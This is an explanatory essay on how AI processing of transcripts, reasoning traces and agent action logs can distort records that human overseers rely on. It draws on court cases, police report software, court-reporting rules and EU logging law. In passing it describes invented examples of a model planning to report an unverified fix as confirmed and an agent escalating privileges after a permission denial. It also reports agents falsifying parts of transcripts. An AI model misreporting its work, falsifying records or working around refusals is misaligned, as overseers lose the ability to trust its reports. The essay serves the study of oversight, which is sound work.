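# Fidelity standards for AI-generated records used in human oversight

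## Why human overseers depend on records that AI writes

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does, judge it, and can correct or stop it. Much of that judging happens afterwards, from records such as transcripts of what someone said, text a model generated while it worked, and logs of the commands it ran. Increasingly, another AI transcribes, tidies, shortens or labels these records before a person reads them. Judges and police supervisors also rely on records when they rule on events they did not witness. A fidelity standard sets rules for what this processing must keep, what it may drop and how a reader can check the result. Court reporters worked under similar rules long before AI, and one of the clearest recent examples of what can go wrong also comes from a court.

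On June 15, 2026, Judge Terrence Berg of the federal district court in eastern Michigan decided *U.S. v. Smith*. Smith had asked the court to exclude what he told two detectives in an interview the day after his arrest, along with evidence from an earlier police entry into his home. The government had given the court and the defence an AI-generated transcript of the interview, in which Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Berg listened to the audio and found that the first word was wrong. Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Berg corrected the text in a footnote, which the legal news site eDiscovery Today quotes.

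That word had no bearing on the entry into the home, but the dispute over the interview depended on it. Police in the United States who question a suspect in custody must first tell him of his rights to silence and to a lawyer (the *Miranda* warnings), and must stop if he asks for a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as asking in *Davis v. United States* (1994). Davis, a sailor suspected of murder, had agreed to talk to naval investigators without a lawyer. About an hour and a half into the interview, he said, "Maybe I should ..." The investigators asked whether he was requesting one. He said no, and the interview went on for another hour. The Court held that a suspect must request a lawyer unambiguously, in words that a reasonable officer in the circumstances would take as a request. If he does not, officers may continue and do not have to ask what he meant. The test is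 objective, so what the suspect privately wanted does not settle the question.

The "maybe" therefore mattered a good deal. Yet the interview ended when Davis said, "I think I want a lawyer before I say anything else," even though "I think" also softens the sentence. A softening phrase does not automatically cancel a request, so the reader needs the whole sentence. A transcriber who removed both phrases would have recorded the first remark as "I should talk to a lawyer," which looks much more like a request than what Davis said.

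Courts have found suspects' questions about lawyers as unclear as statements hedged with "maybe". A federal appeals court in Chicago held that a bank robbery suspect who asked "Am I going to be able to get an attorney?" had not clearly requested one, according to the government's 2010 brief by Kagan, Breuer and Watson in *Shabaz v. United States*. The legal question depended on the full sentence, but an FBI agent testified that he had heard the word "attorney" or "lawyer" and did not remember the context. A magistrate judge had to settle the wording by deciding whose testimony to believe.

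Berg had a recording, so he could do better. He denied the motion after finding that Smith never unambiguously asked for a lawyer. He did not have to decide whether "But I need to have an attorney here" would have counted as an unambiguous request, though the defence would have had a strong argument that it did, because the sentence plainly states a present need.

His method was to play the audio. He noted that no court reporter had verified the transcript and that the government supplied it "for convenience in following the audio recording." The pattern jury instructions of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Michigan, already tell jurors that the recording is the evidence and the transcript only a guide. Where the two differ, jurors must go by what they heard, and where they could not make out the recording, they must ignore the transcript. The commentary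 to the instruction suggests that jurors may not manage this. It quotes a 1994 ruling that when a tape is unintelligible, the transcript becomes "in the minds of the jurors, the evidence itself," and that a warning from the judge does not undo the harm.

The error in *Smith* would have helped the defendant. In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, Patrice (2026) criticizes the rule in *Davis v. United States* (1994) and argues that the law ought to reach the result the software produced by mistake. Justice Souter, writing for four of the nine justices in *Davis*, also rejected the rule. He would have required officers to clarify an ambiguous mention of a lawyer before continuing, and even the majority conceded that its rule may disadvantage suspects who are frightened or not good with words. But Souter's rule needs an accurate record just as much, since a demand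 would end the questioning and an unclear remark would only oblige the officers to ask about it. The opposite error, a demand transcribed as a question, would deprive a suspect of a right he had properly claimed. Even readers who know that a transcript may contain such errors therefore cannot correct for them by favoring one side.

### From the event to the verdict

An overseer who was not present for an event learns about it through a chain of records. A device or program first captures the event, and the earliest capture that still exists is the source record, such as an audio file, the reasoning text a model generated, or an unedited log of an agent's actions. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands on a computer.) A person or program then uses the source record to make a derived record, such as a transcript, a cleaned text, a summary or a label.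 The overseer reads only the derived record and decides, for example, whether a confession is admissible or whether an agent is safe to release.

Each step can lose something or add something. If a microphone misses a mumbled word, or a logging program never captures one of the channels an agent used, no later step can recover it. In *Smith*, the capture was good and the error came in at the transcript. At the last step, the risk is that people come to treat the text in front of them as the event, as the commentary warned about jurors. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, similarly divides its field into logging, structuring and mining, which correspond roughly to making the source record, making the derived record and drawing conclusions from it. The survey lists open problems at every stage, including whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the structured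 version of it is valid, and whether the claims analysts build on it are valid.

A chain can also break down without anyone finding an error in it. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Arizona, had to decide at an initial hearing whether there was probable cause to hold a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving on October 29, 2026. The trooper's report made a strong case. It described a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). But the report ended with a notice that the trooper had produced it with help from a program called Truleo AI. The notice also claimed that everything in the report rested "solely on the officer's account," as quoted in Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police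 report disclosure* (2026). Fenzel released the man, saying he could not meaningfully weigh the allegations without knowing whether an AI had written all or part of them.

The ruling is open to argument. A lawyer for the trooper's department told ABC News that the trooper remains the author of the report, must check the draft against body-camera footage, and must get a supervisor's review. On that view, a report the trooper has checked and submitted is the trooper's own word, even if software drafted it. Still, a general assurance at the foot of a page does not let a reader tell which details the trooper remembered and which the software supplied. Berg could compare his transcript with the audio, but Fenzel could not reconstruct how the derived record before him was made, and he declined to rely on any of it.

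### What processing does to speech, reasoning and actions

People who oversee AI, or who judge events they did not witness, mostly use three kinds of record: speech transcripts, which are the oldest kind, reasoning traces and action logs. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards an answer, before giving it. Outsiders often see only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or filtered version of the trace. An action log lists, in order, an agent's commands, its tool calls (requests to other programs) and their results.

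AI processing does roughly three things to these records, and any of them can happen to any kind. The examples that follow are invented.

Cleaning takes out what looks like noise, so that the text reads smoothly.

> Source record: "I saw him, no, I saw somebody take the keys, um, I think before lunch."  
> Derived record: "I saw somebody take the keys before lunch."

A verbatim transcript would give the first line as it stands, because it keeps the words as spoken, including errors and changes of thought. A clean verbatim transcript leaves out fillers, false starts and repetitions. Few readers will miss the "um", but "I saw him, no, I saw somebody" contains information an investigator would need. It is a repair, meaning a speaker's or writer's correction of something just said, together with the original words. It shows that the witness first referred to a particular man and then took it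 back, which an investigator would want to ask about. "I think" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. Removing it turns the witness's guess about the time into a definite statement.

Summarizing replaces a long text with a short one.

> Source record: "Tests pass now, not sure why. Maybe the cache hid the failure. I never reran the third test. I'll report it as fixed."  
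> Derived record: "The model fixed the bug and confirmed that the tests pass."

Here the processing has added a claim of confirming, though nothing in the trace amounts to that. It has also replaced the fact most useful to an overseer, that the model was going to report a success it had reason to doubt, with a sentence that would raise no suspicion.

Normalizing changes a record to fit a standard form, such as correct grammar or a fixed log format.

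The source record shows that an attempt to delete the folder "build" failed because permission was denied, and that a retry with administrator rights succeeded. The derived record lists only the action (delete_folder), the target (build) and the status (success), omitting the denial and the use of administrator rights.

Every field in the second line is accurate, but the format has no field to show that the computer refused the agent's first attempt and the agent worked around the refusal. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends scanning agent logs for standard error messages such as "permission denied", but that scan would find nothing in the normalized log.

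Fidelity is how far a derived record lets a reader draw the same conclusions they would draw from the source record. Counting correct words does not measure this. In *Smith*, the AI transcript got seven of the eight words in the disputed sentence right, but the sentence was useless for the question before the court. Fidelity also depends on what the reader wants to know. The transcript would have been enough for someone who only needed to know whether Smith mentioned a lawyer.

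Fidelity is also different from truth. If a witness lies, a faithful transcript preserves the lie. With AI agents, the source record itself can be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which followed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. An exact copy of a falsified passage is faithful but false. Checking the copy against its source will never expose the falsification, because the two agree. Exposing it requires other evidence about the event, such as a second record that the agent had no way to alter. Conversely, a summary that drops a witness's "I think" may turn out to be correct about the time of day, but it is still unfaithful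 because its reader had no way of knowing that the witness was unsure.

### Volume, cost and readability

Reading only the source records is feasible for a police interview, and Berg did it, but it has mostly stopped being feasible for AI agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, examines one run in which an agent had to carry out a machine learning study and write it up. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them in the delegated work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read this single attempt at a single task. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow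 in step with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. A final score or finished paper cannot replace the transcripts, because it omits abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test.

The Hugging Face investigators faced the same limit under more pressure. Three people spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises, with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They could not have read them all themselves in that time, and Wijk and colleagues write that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents." They estimate that they used around $400,000 worth of model access, which they received free.

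AI appeals to police because it can save officers time. Jones (2026) found in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments have adopted AI for writing reports because it promises efficiency, while the prosecutor of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution. How much time the tools save depends on how carefully officers check the drafts. A trooper who compares each draft with the body-camera footage, as the Arizona policy requires, saves less time, and the officers who would benefit most from the software have the least time for checking.

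The remaining reason is readability. Lawyers want a transcript because audio is slow to search and hard to quote. Raw agent logs are even harder to read. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes them as unstructured flat text without common standards, where a single long task can pass 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. The tools that look for failures also need a standard format. Someone has to normalize and shorten such a log before anybody can use it, so a rule against all processing would in practice leave most source records unread.

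Pilditch and colleagues fear that evaluators will end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims." A model that labels an agent's behaviour produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to spot. Agreement between several models does not show that a label is correct. Their software, Transect, uses models to divide a run into phases and label them, and it links each label to the transcript turns it describes. A reviewer who doubts a label can read those turns, if someone has kept the transcript.

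## Keeping the original and every version made from it

Berg could correct the transcript in *Smith* only because someone had kept the audio. Before setting any rule about hedges or pauses, a fidelity standard should therefore require people to preserve the source record unaltered and to note how each derived record was made from it.

Police in England and Wales have carried out the first duty for decades. Officers used to write up interviews with suspects afterwards, from memory, and in several notorious cases they distorted the suspect's words or made them up. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 brought in audio recording. An officer now seals a master copy in front of the suspect to reassure them that nobody will tamper with it. *Tapes, transcripts and trials* (Haworth, 2018) traces what happens to the recorded words after that. Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, compared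 recordings with the official written records and questioned a group of the clerks who type them.

The clerk works from a second copy of the recording and usually types a summary that includes some passages word for word. Prosecutors use this document to decide on charges. Courts admit it at trial as a "copy" of the recording, and by custom a police witness reads the officer's lines aloud while the prosecutor generally reads the suspect's.

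In one case, police questioned a man about a knife he had picked up in his own home. The official record transcribes about 7 minutes of the 15-minute interview. The man complained that the officers had already seen he was all right and left, and he asked why they hadn't stayed away. The record omits this and instead attributes the visit to his ex-wife's phone call and the officers' "subsequent concern for him", a motive that nobody mentions in that part of the recording. The same cut removed the man's account of swearing at the officers, so it did not only hurt him.

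The clerks had no guidance on silence either. When a suspect did not answer, one typed "no audible reply" and another sometimes typed "defendant refuses to reply". The choice of phrase can matter at trial because English juries may, under certain conditions, hold it against a defendant that he failed to mention in interview a fact he later relies on. Reading a transcript aloud in court also adds errors. At the trial of Harold Shipman, a doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, a police witness read out an interview in which Shipman was asked about the "but" in his answer "I've no knowledge of it but ...". The witness skipped the "but", and the prosecutor had to ask him to read the passage again.

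Haworth contrasts this with physical evidence, which police guard strictly against contamination. Interview talk changes at each stage, yet the courts treat it as the same thing. She grants that England does better than most European countries, which rely on written summaries without recordings. Her examples also cannot show how often serious distortion occurs, since they consist of a few extracts and one conversation with clerks at a single force. But her main point does not depend on frequency. The sealed master recording stays intact, but people rarely go back to the audio once a transcript exists. Preserving the original achieves little unless readers of the derived record know that it is derived and can get back to the source.

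### A seal for digital files

For a digital file, a cryptographic hash does the job of the seal. A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives one that looks unrelated. The function is also designed to make it practically impossible to construct a different file with a given hash. Because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, someone guessing blindly would need around 10⁷⁷ attempts. A judge who receives a recording in December can confirm that it has not changed by computing its hash and checking that it matches the one an officer noted in June.

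A log that an agent falsified before it was hashed will still match its hash, so a match does not show that a recording is complete or true. Converting audio to another format also changes the hash, even when nobody could hear a difference. Whoever captures the event should therefore compute the hash before any conversion or noise reduction. The hash must also be stored where the keeper of the file cannot edit it, or the keeper could replace both.

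Anyone can reset a computer's clock, so it is safer to get the timestamp from an outside service. The service receives the file's hash but not its content, adds the time, and signs the two together. The signature proves that the file existed by that time, but not that the interview took place that day.

The rest of the procedure is bookkeeping. An invented register for a police interview might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

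| Version | Made from | Made by | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audio | Source record | Room recorder, June 3, 10:02 to 10:47 | 7be1... |
| 2. AI transcript | 1 | Named model and version; prompt: "Transcribe, leaving out fillers" | c09a... |
| 3. Corrected transcript | 2, checked against 1 | Officer A, with a list of 14 changes | 51d4... |
| 4. Two-page summary | 3 | Named model and version; full prompt attached | e8f2... |

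Each line should also carry its own timestamp, a deletion date and a list of who may open the file.

A reader can tell from the prompt in line 2 that the "um"s are missing because someone asked for their removal, not because the suspect spoke fluently. The second column shows that the summary came from the corrected transcript, so any error the officer missed may have passed into it. The register has to point to the output that people read. Keeping only the audio, the model's name and the prompt may not be enough to reproduce that transcript, because a language model can produce different text from the same input, and vendors replace their models.

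An action log can go into the same kind of register, provided it covers the sub-agents as well as the main agent.

### Originals and summaries in American courts

Article X of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs*, governs when one record can stand in for another in U.S. federal courts. Rule 1002 requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the original, unless another rule or a statute makes an exception. Courts usually accept a duplicate, which Rule 1001 defines as a counterpart that "accurately reproduces the original" through a mechanical, electronic or similar process. A copied audio file fits this definition, but an AI transcript, though also made electronically, fits it badly because it turns sound into text and loses the tone of voice. As worded, the American rule therefore avoids accepting a transcript as a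 copy of the tape, which is the step Haworth criticizes.

The rule covers the content of a recording but not the recorded event, so a detective may still testify from memory about what a suspect told him. For electronic information, any readable output counts as an original if it "accurately reflects the information". A normalized log with no field for refused commands would arguably fail that test, but someone would first have to notice that the field was missing.

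*Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* lets a court admit a summary of material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party offering the summary must give the other parties the originals or duplicates to examine or copy, and the court may order that party to produce them. The log of a long agent run would easily count as voluminous.

Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 was amended on December 1, 2024 to allow such a summary whether or not the underlying records are also in evidence. Some courts had told jurors that these summaries were "not evidence". The committee responsible for the rules called this a mistake and said that the summary is itself evidence. Crushendo's study guide *FRE 1006 Summaries* gives the amended version as current in November 2026. A jury may thus decide a case on a summary without seeing the records behind it, so the other side's access to the originals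 is the main protection against a bad summary.

Neither rule requires anyone to keep records. They apply when a party brings evidence to court, and the source may be gone by then. Rule 1004 allows other proof of a lost original's content unless the party offering it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days might therefore get a surviving summary admitted.

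### The European logging duties

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for creating and keeping logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name) to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (the organizations that use it). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

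As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues.

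Even when they apply, they will cover only part of what a fidelity standard needs. A log of events need not contain the prompt or the text the system produced. The 2024 text also exempts many systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", and a tool that only transcribes may well qualify. Six months is also short, because a criminal appeal or a medical lawsuit can begin years after the event.

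### Draft One and California's first-draft rule

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that the software did not save the text it generated. Officers edited the draft and pasted it into their department's own system, and the draft was lost when they closed the window. A senior Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

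Another Axon director defended the design by comparing it to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft of a report they type themselves. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, but on this point it has the better argument. Comparing the machine's draft with the final report shows which claims the officer added and which he merely left in, rather than just how his own wording developed, and that is close to what Commissioner Fenzel wanted to know in Arizona. Axon also saw some use in comparing the two versions. In a June 2025 document about a project to analyse edits, Axon (2025) describes comparing the generated draft with the report the officer submitted.

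The lack of records made even simple questions hard to answer. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list which of their reports Draft One had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure line in reports written with Draft One's help, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 of them from about four months. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept AI-assisted narratives.

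California's SB 524, enacted in 2025 as section 13663 of the Penal Code, requires a police agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep, for the same period, an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. According to EFF, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and a certification of accuracy, which is little more than the notice that Fenzel found inadequate.

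According to the California Legislature's summary, an early version of the California bill would have required agencies to keep all drafts. Amendments limited some of the duties to first drafts and trimmed the audit trail, according to the legislature's floor analysis of *SB 524* (2025). The compromise is defensible because a defence lawyer can compare the AI's first draft with the officer's signed version to see what changed, and the intermediate versions would rarely add much.

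Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting that retains the original draft, along with new audit entries for each time someone downloads or deletes a draft. The setting is off by default, so an agency in California has to switch it on. A second setting deletes drafts when the agency deletes the associated footage. Axon advises agencies that keep reports longer than footage to leave this setting off, and a California agency that ignored this advice could break the law without noticing. Section 13663 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't say how long to keep it, so an agency can still have a draft after deleting the recording that a reader would need to check it.

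Axon also does not store the extra details that an officer can type or dictate before Draft One writes the narrative. The software works these notes into the text, but Axon records only that the officer supplied some. If a first draft states that the suspect "appeared nervous" and nothing in the audio supports this, the phrase might come from the officer's notes or the model might have invented it. A reviewer cannot tell which from the retained draft. It is also unclear which version counts as the first draft if the officer asks for a longer one and the software rewrites the text.

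Even people inside the police department may be unable to play the recordings. By default, a new user role in Axon's evidence system lets people read transcripts and use Draft One but not play recordings. An officer with those permissions could sign a report without being able to check it against its source.

### One clinic visit, four records

Hospitals must make the same choice about far more routine events. Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. A single visit can produce an audio file, a transcript, an AI draft and the doctor's corrected, signed note.

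Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, which advises health systems, have proposed ways to sort such material. Alaap Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed into the medical record, leave drafts and advisory output to a retention policy, and store system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. James Flynn asks whether an AI output "materially informed or documented clinical decision-making". Both want an uncluttered clinical note. Flynn also warns that keeping too much creates a litigation risk.

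They are surely right about treatment, since the next doctor needs a page she can read in a minute. But suppose a patient says, "I think I stopped the tablets, maybe last week," the scribe drafts "Patient stopped medication last week," and the doctor signs. Under Shah's scheme the signed sentence enters the medical record, while the audio and transcript would presumably be treated like the drafts and kept or deleted under hospital policy. If another doctor later relies on the date and the patient comes to harm, only the audio or an accurate transcript can show that the patient was unsure. Flynn's test works badly here. The scribe dropped the patient's doubt, so it never informed the decision, and the test therefore gives no reason to keep evidence of it.

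Shah's separate repository could solve the problem if the hospital linked each note to its audio and kept the audio for as long as a patient could bring a claim. That is much longer than many hospitals will want to keep it, and their reasons deserve consideration.

### The case against keeping everything

Privacy is the strongest reason not to keep every version. A body camera in someone's home records children, neighbours and medicine bottles, and a consultation may cover things the patient has told nobody else. Every stored copy can leak or be used for a purpose the speaker never agreed to. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. California bars AI vendors from selling or sharing what police give them to process, but gives them broad permission to use it to fix faults, reduce bias and refine their systems.

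Restricting access solves part of this. The English master copy shows that an organization can keep a recording without giving all its staff access, and a register can note each time someone opens a file. If outsiders need to see part of a record, the keeper can give them a redacted copy, register it as another derived record, and leave the original sealed. Axon's records system is currently worse, because it deletes the whole AI draft when an agency redacts a narrative as part of a partial sealing. Axon suggests downloading the draft beforehand.

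Because access controls can fail, the source also needs a deletion date. A sensible rule would tie that date to the use of the record made from it. As long as a transcript can help convict someone, or a note can guide a patient's treatment, the source should remain available. Once nobody can rely on the derived record, the keeper can delete both. A fixed period such as six months is easier to administer, but it is unrelated to when a dispute might arise.

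Keeping these records costs less than it might seem. At roughly four characters a token, the 13 million tokens in Pilditch and colleagues' example come to about 52 megabytes, less than an hour of ordinary compressed audio. Video takes far more space. The larger expense is paying people to search the files, redact them and answer requests for them. Haworth accepts that police cannot afford a full transcript of every interview. Keeping the original recording costs much less than making a transcript from it, and lets someone produce a full transcript later for the few cases that need one.

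Flynn's warning and Axon's "disclosure headaches" both concern legal exposure. A hospital might fairly object that a machine suggestion could look damning to a jury even if no doctor read it. California's section 13663 addresses this concern for police officers by not treating an AI draft, including its mistakes, as the officer's statement. Where the retained draft shows that the final report is wrong, exposure is the reason for keeping it. Deleting records also carries legal risk, since federal courts can penalize a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

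The last objection is that people may say less if they know a recording will be kept. English police made this argument against taping interviews in the 1980s, fearing that suspects would stop talking. Haworth reports that this fear and many others proved unfounded in field trials, and that officers soon found the tapes helped the prosecution more than the defence. The finding may not apply to a patient describing a drinking problem, who can choose what to disclose and may not trust the hospital's access rules. A clinic could reasonably let such a patient refuse the recording, or delete the audio early.

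If the audio is deleted, the register entry should stay, with the hash and the date and reason for deletion. The hash can be used to check whether a copy found later is genuine, but not to recover the recording. A very short text, such as a name, could be recovered by hashing likely guesses, so the register needs protection too. The surviving note should carry a plain warning that it can no longer be checked against the audio.

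## What court reporters must write down, may leave out and must certify

Few readers of a transcript go back to the recording, so they need a text they can rely on by itself. U.S. federal courts have had common rules for producing transcripts since 1944. The rules are now part of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022), whose chapter on transcripts dates from April 2024. That chapter covers proceedings in the district and bankruptcy courts, so it did not apply to the police interview in *Smith*, but it deals directly with what a transcriber may leave out.

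Many court reporters write on a stenotype, a small keyboard that records syllables in a phonetic shorthand, which software turns into English. Others repeat everything they hear into a mask with a microphone, and speech recognition software sometimes transcribes what they say. Some courts have no reporter in the room, so they record the sound and send the file to a transcriber when someone orders a transcript.

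### The federal rule

A federal transcript must contain all words and other verbal expressions spoken during the proceeding. Grammatical errors, misstatements, clumsy sentences and changes of thought stay as spoken. Reporters normally leave out false starts, stutters, "uhms and ahs" and other verbal tics for readability, but they must keep them "whenever their exclusion could change a statement's meaning." A federal transcript therefore keeps errors, as a verbatim transcript does, but usually omits fillers, as in a clean verbatim transcript.

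This rule preserves most hedges. "Maybe" and "I think" are ordinary words, so the transcript would have kept the sailor's remarks about a lawyer in *Davis* intact. "Like" is harder because a transcriber may treat it as a verbal tic. If a witness says "it took like ten minutes" and the transcriber removes "like", an estimate becomes a measurement. The meaning test should prevent this error if the transcriber applies it.

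Testimony that a judge orders struck also stays in the transcript, along with the order to strike it. The jury must disregard the testimony, but an appeals court would need to read it to decide whether the judge was right to strike it. The same practice would suit other records, where an editor who thinks a passage should carry no weight can mark it and leave it in.

Reporters put their own words in parentheses or brackets, as in "(Recess at 11:30 a.m.)" or "(Nods head up and down)", so readers can see which words nobody spoke. The lawyers, and sometimes the judge, are responsible for mentioning a long pause or a gesture aloud so that it enters the record. If nobody mentions a pause, the transcript looks the same whether the witness took twenty seconds to answer or answered at once.

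The policy calls "inaudible" and "indiscernible" highly undesirable and allows them only where transcription is impossible. This makes sense because a lazy transcriber could otherwise skip anything difficult, but it also puts pressure on transcribers to guess. A wrong guess does more harm than a gap because the reader has no warning of it. The rule would be safer if it let transcribers give a best guess and mark it as one.

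The title page must state the methods used to record the proceeding and produce the transcript. On the last page, the reporter or transcriber signs a certificate whose wording depends on the source. A person who worked from audio certifies a correct transcript "from the official electronic sound recording," which covers the match between text and recording but not the quality of the recording itself. A person who worked from another reporter's shorthand certifies the text only "to the best of my ability" and adds that she has no stake in the case. Under the federal Court Reporters Act, courts presume that a certified transcript is correct until someone shows otherwise.

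Anyone who wants to show that a transcript is wrong needs its source. The clerk of court keeps the original shorthand notes, and the public may inspect them free of charge. Because each reporter's shorthand is partly personal, courts may require departing reporters to hand over their dictionaries, the files that match their strokes to English words. But the notes contain only what the reporter chose to write. If she didn't write an "um", they cannot show whether the witness said one. Many reporters also make a backup audio recording, which could show this, but federal policy treats a backup made for the reporter's own convenience as her personal property. The public has no right to hear it unless it covers an arraignment, plea or sentencing and the reporter has filed it with the clerk.

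### The stricter Texas rule

Texas Courts' *Uniform Format Manual*, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in its present form in 2010, applies to depositions (sworn questioning before trial, outside the courtroom) as well as to court hearings. Its rule on editing speech copies almost word for word the federal list of what reporters must keep, but it has no exception for false starts or fillers. A separate rule requires reporters to include all English words "and other verbal expressions". The manual does not mention "um", but the natural reading is that a Texas reporter must write it down.

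The manual distinguishes "uh-huh," which means yes, from "huh-uh," which means no, and reporters should write whichever one they heard. The spellings contain the same letters in a different order, so mixing them up reverses the recorded answer.

Texas also gives reporters more freedom to record what people do without speaking. Lawyers are still mainly responsible for describing gestures and long pauses, but if they don't, the reporter may add a note. The recommended notes include "(Pausing)", "(Weeping)" and "(No verbal response)". The English police clerks in Haworth's study could have used the last of these, because it records a suspect's silence without attributing a motive.

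### One exchange under different rules

Commercial transcription firms often follow a third approach. DBF's *Clean Verbatim* (2026), a guide to transcribing depositions and other sworn statements, tells transcribers to clean up what lawyers and investigators say but keep every sound the witness makes. Transcribers remove fillers, stutters, false starts and habitual openings such as "okay" and "so" from the questioners' speech, and change "gonna" to "going to".

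The invented exchange below, in which a lawyer asks about a car accident, shows how the rules differ. The last row shows the result if a transcriber cleans up both speakers' words and also replaces "uh-huh" with "yes", as some firms do.

| Rule | Lawyer | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| As spoken | "Okay. So when Dan got out -- um, did you see who was driving?" | "Uh-huh. It was, um, Dan -- somebody in Dan's jacket." |
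| Texas | Same as spoken | Same as spoken |
| Federal, with the "um"s judged harmless | "Okay. So when Dan got out -- did you see who was driving?" | "Uh-huh. It was Dan -- somebody in Dan's jacket." |
| DBF | "Did you see who was driving?" | Same as spoken |
| Both speakers cleaned | "Did you see who was driving?" | "Yes. It was somebody in Dan's jacket." |

The last version omits the correction, so a reader would never learn that the witness first named Dan. The federal rule should preserve the correction. Under that rule, a change of thought always stays in and a false start normally comes out, but the *Guide* defines neither term, and "Dan --" might be either. The label makes no difference here, because dropping a name plainly could change the meaning, but it would matter a good deal in closer cases. DBF defines a false start as an incomplete phrase that the speaker quickly abandons or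 corrects, which describes many of the corrections an investigator would most want to see.

DBF's version keeps the witness's words but leaves out the words the lawyer abandoned. The lawyer said "when Dan got out" before asking who was driving, and the witness may have said "Dan" because the lawyer just had. Without the lawyer's words, the name seems to come from the witness's own memory. DBF gives a similar example of its own, in which "It looks like-- is the driver still in the right turn lane?" loses its first three words, which might have suggested an answer.

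The firm's approach assumes that testimony comes from the witness and that the lawyer's words are incidental. That is true of a repeated "okay", but not of words that could influence the answer, because an answer only makes sense as a response to what the witness heard. The firm makes this worse by telling transcribers to remove a questioner's false start when it overlaps with someone else's speech, without marking the overlap. The reader then cannot see that two people were talking at once. DBF does require full verbatim for everyone in body-camera footage, interviews and phone calls. This exception is sensible because a court may have to assess an officer's hints and pressure in a police interview.

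### Deciding what matters before the dispute

Under the federal rule, the transcriber must predict whether leaving out a sound could change the meaning, often before anyone knows which sentence the parties will dispute. Suppose that nobody at the accident trial disputes who was driving. The lawyer's "when Dan got out" looks like a harmless false start, and a reasonable reporter might drop it. If Dan appeals a year later on the ground that the lawyer suggested his name to the witness, the transcript will be missing the most important evidence on that point.

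A reporter who has sat through a trial has heard the arguments, and many people order transcripts only after the verdict, when the main issues are clear. But a new lawyer handling the appeal usually needs the transcript to find out what went wrong, so the reporter finishes it before that lawyer decides what to argue.

The word "could" is also vague. One careful reporter might take it to cover any change of meaning that someone might conceivably argue for and keep nearly every hesitation, which would make the federal rule effectively the same as the Texas rule. Another might take it to cover only changes to the literal content and keep almost no "um", and both would be following the rule. The same *Guide* gives no example of an "um" that a reporter must keep, though it fixes the page at 25 lines and the type at 10 letters to the inch, and forbids any departure from its format because parties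 pay by the page.

The omission is also unmarked, so a reader who sees "It was Dan" cannot tell whether the witness said it smoothly or the reporter tidied it.

Still, there are good reasons to drop fillers. A day of testimony can contain hundreds of them, which makes the transcript longer and more expensive. They can also make a nervous witness look dishonest or stupid on paper, even though nobody in the room had that impression. And they add work for a reporter writing shorthand at 225 words a minute.

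Most of these reasons support giving readers a clean copy but don't require it to be the only one. Where audio exists, a transcriber can make a full transcript, produce the readable version from it, and keep both. The judgment about meaning is then reversible, because a lawyer who discovers a year later that an "um" matters can look it up. Typing both versions by hand would have been too much work, but software can strip the fillers from a full transcript in seconds. This works only if the full transcript actually contains them.

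### Changes after the reporter has finished

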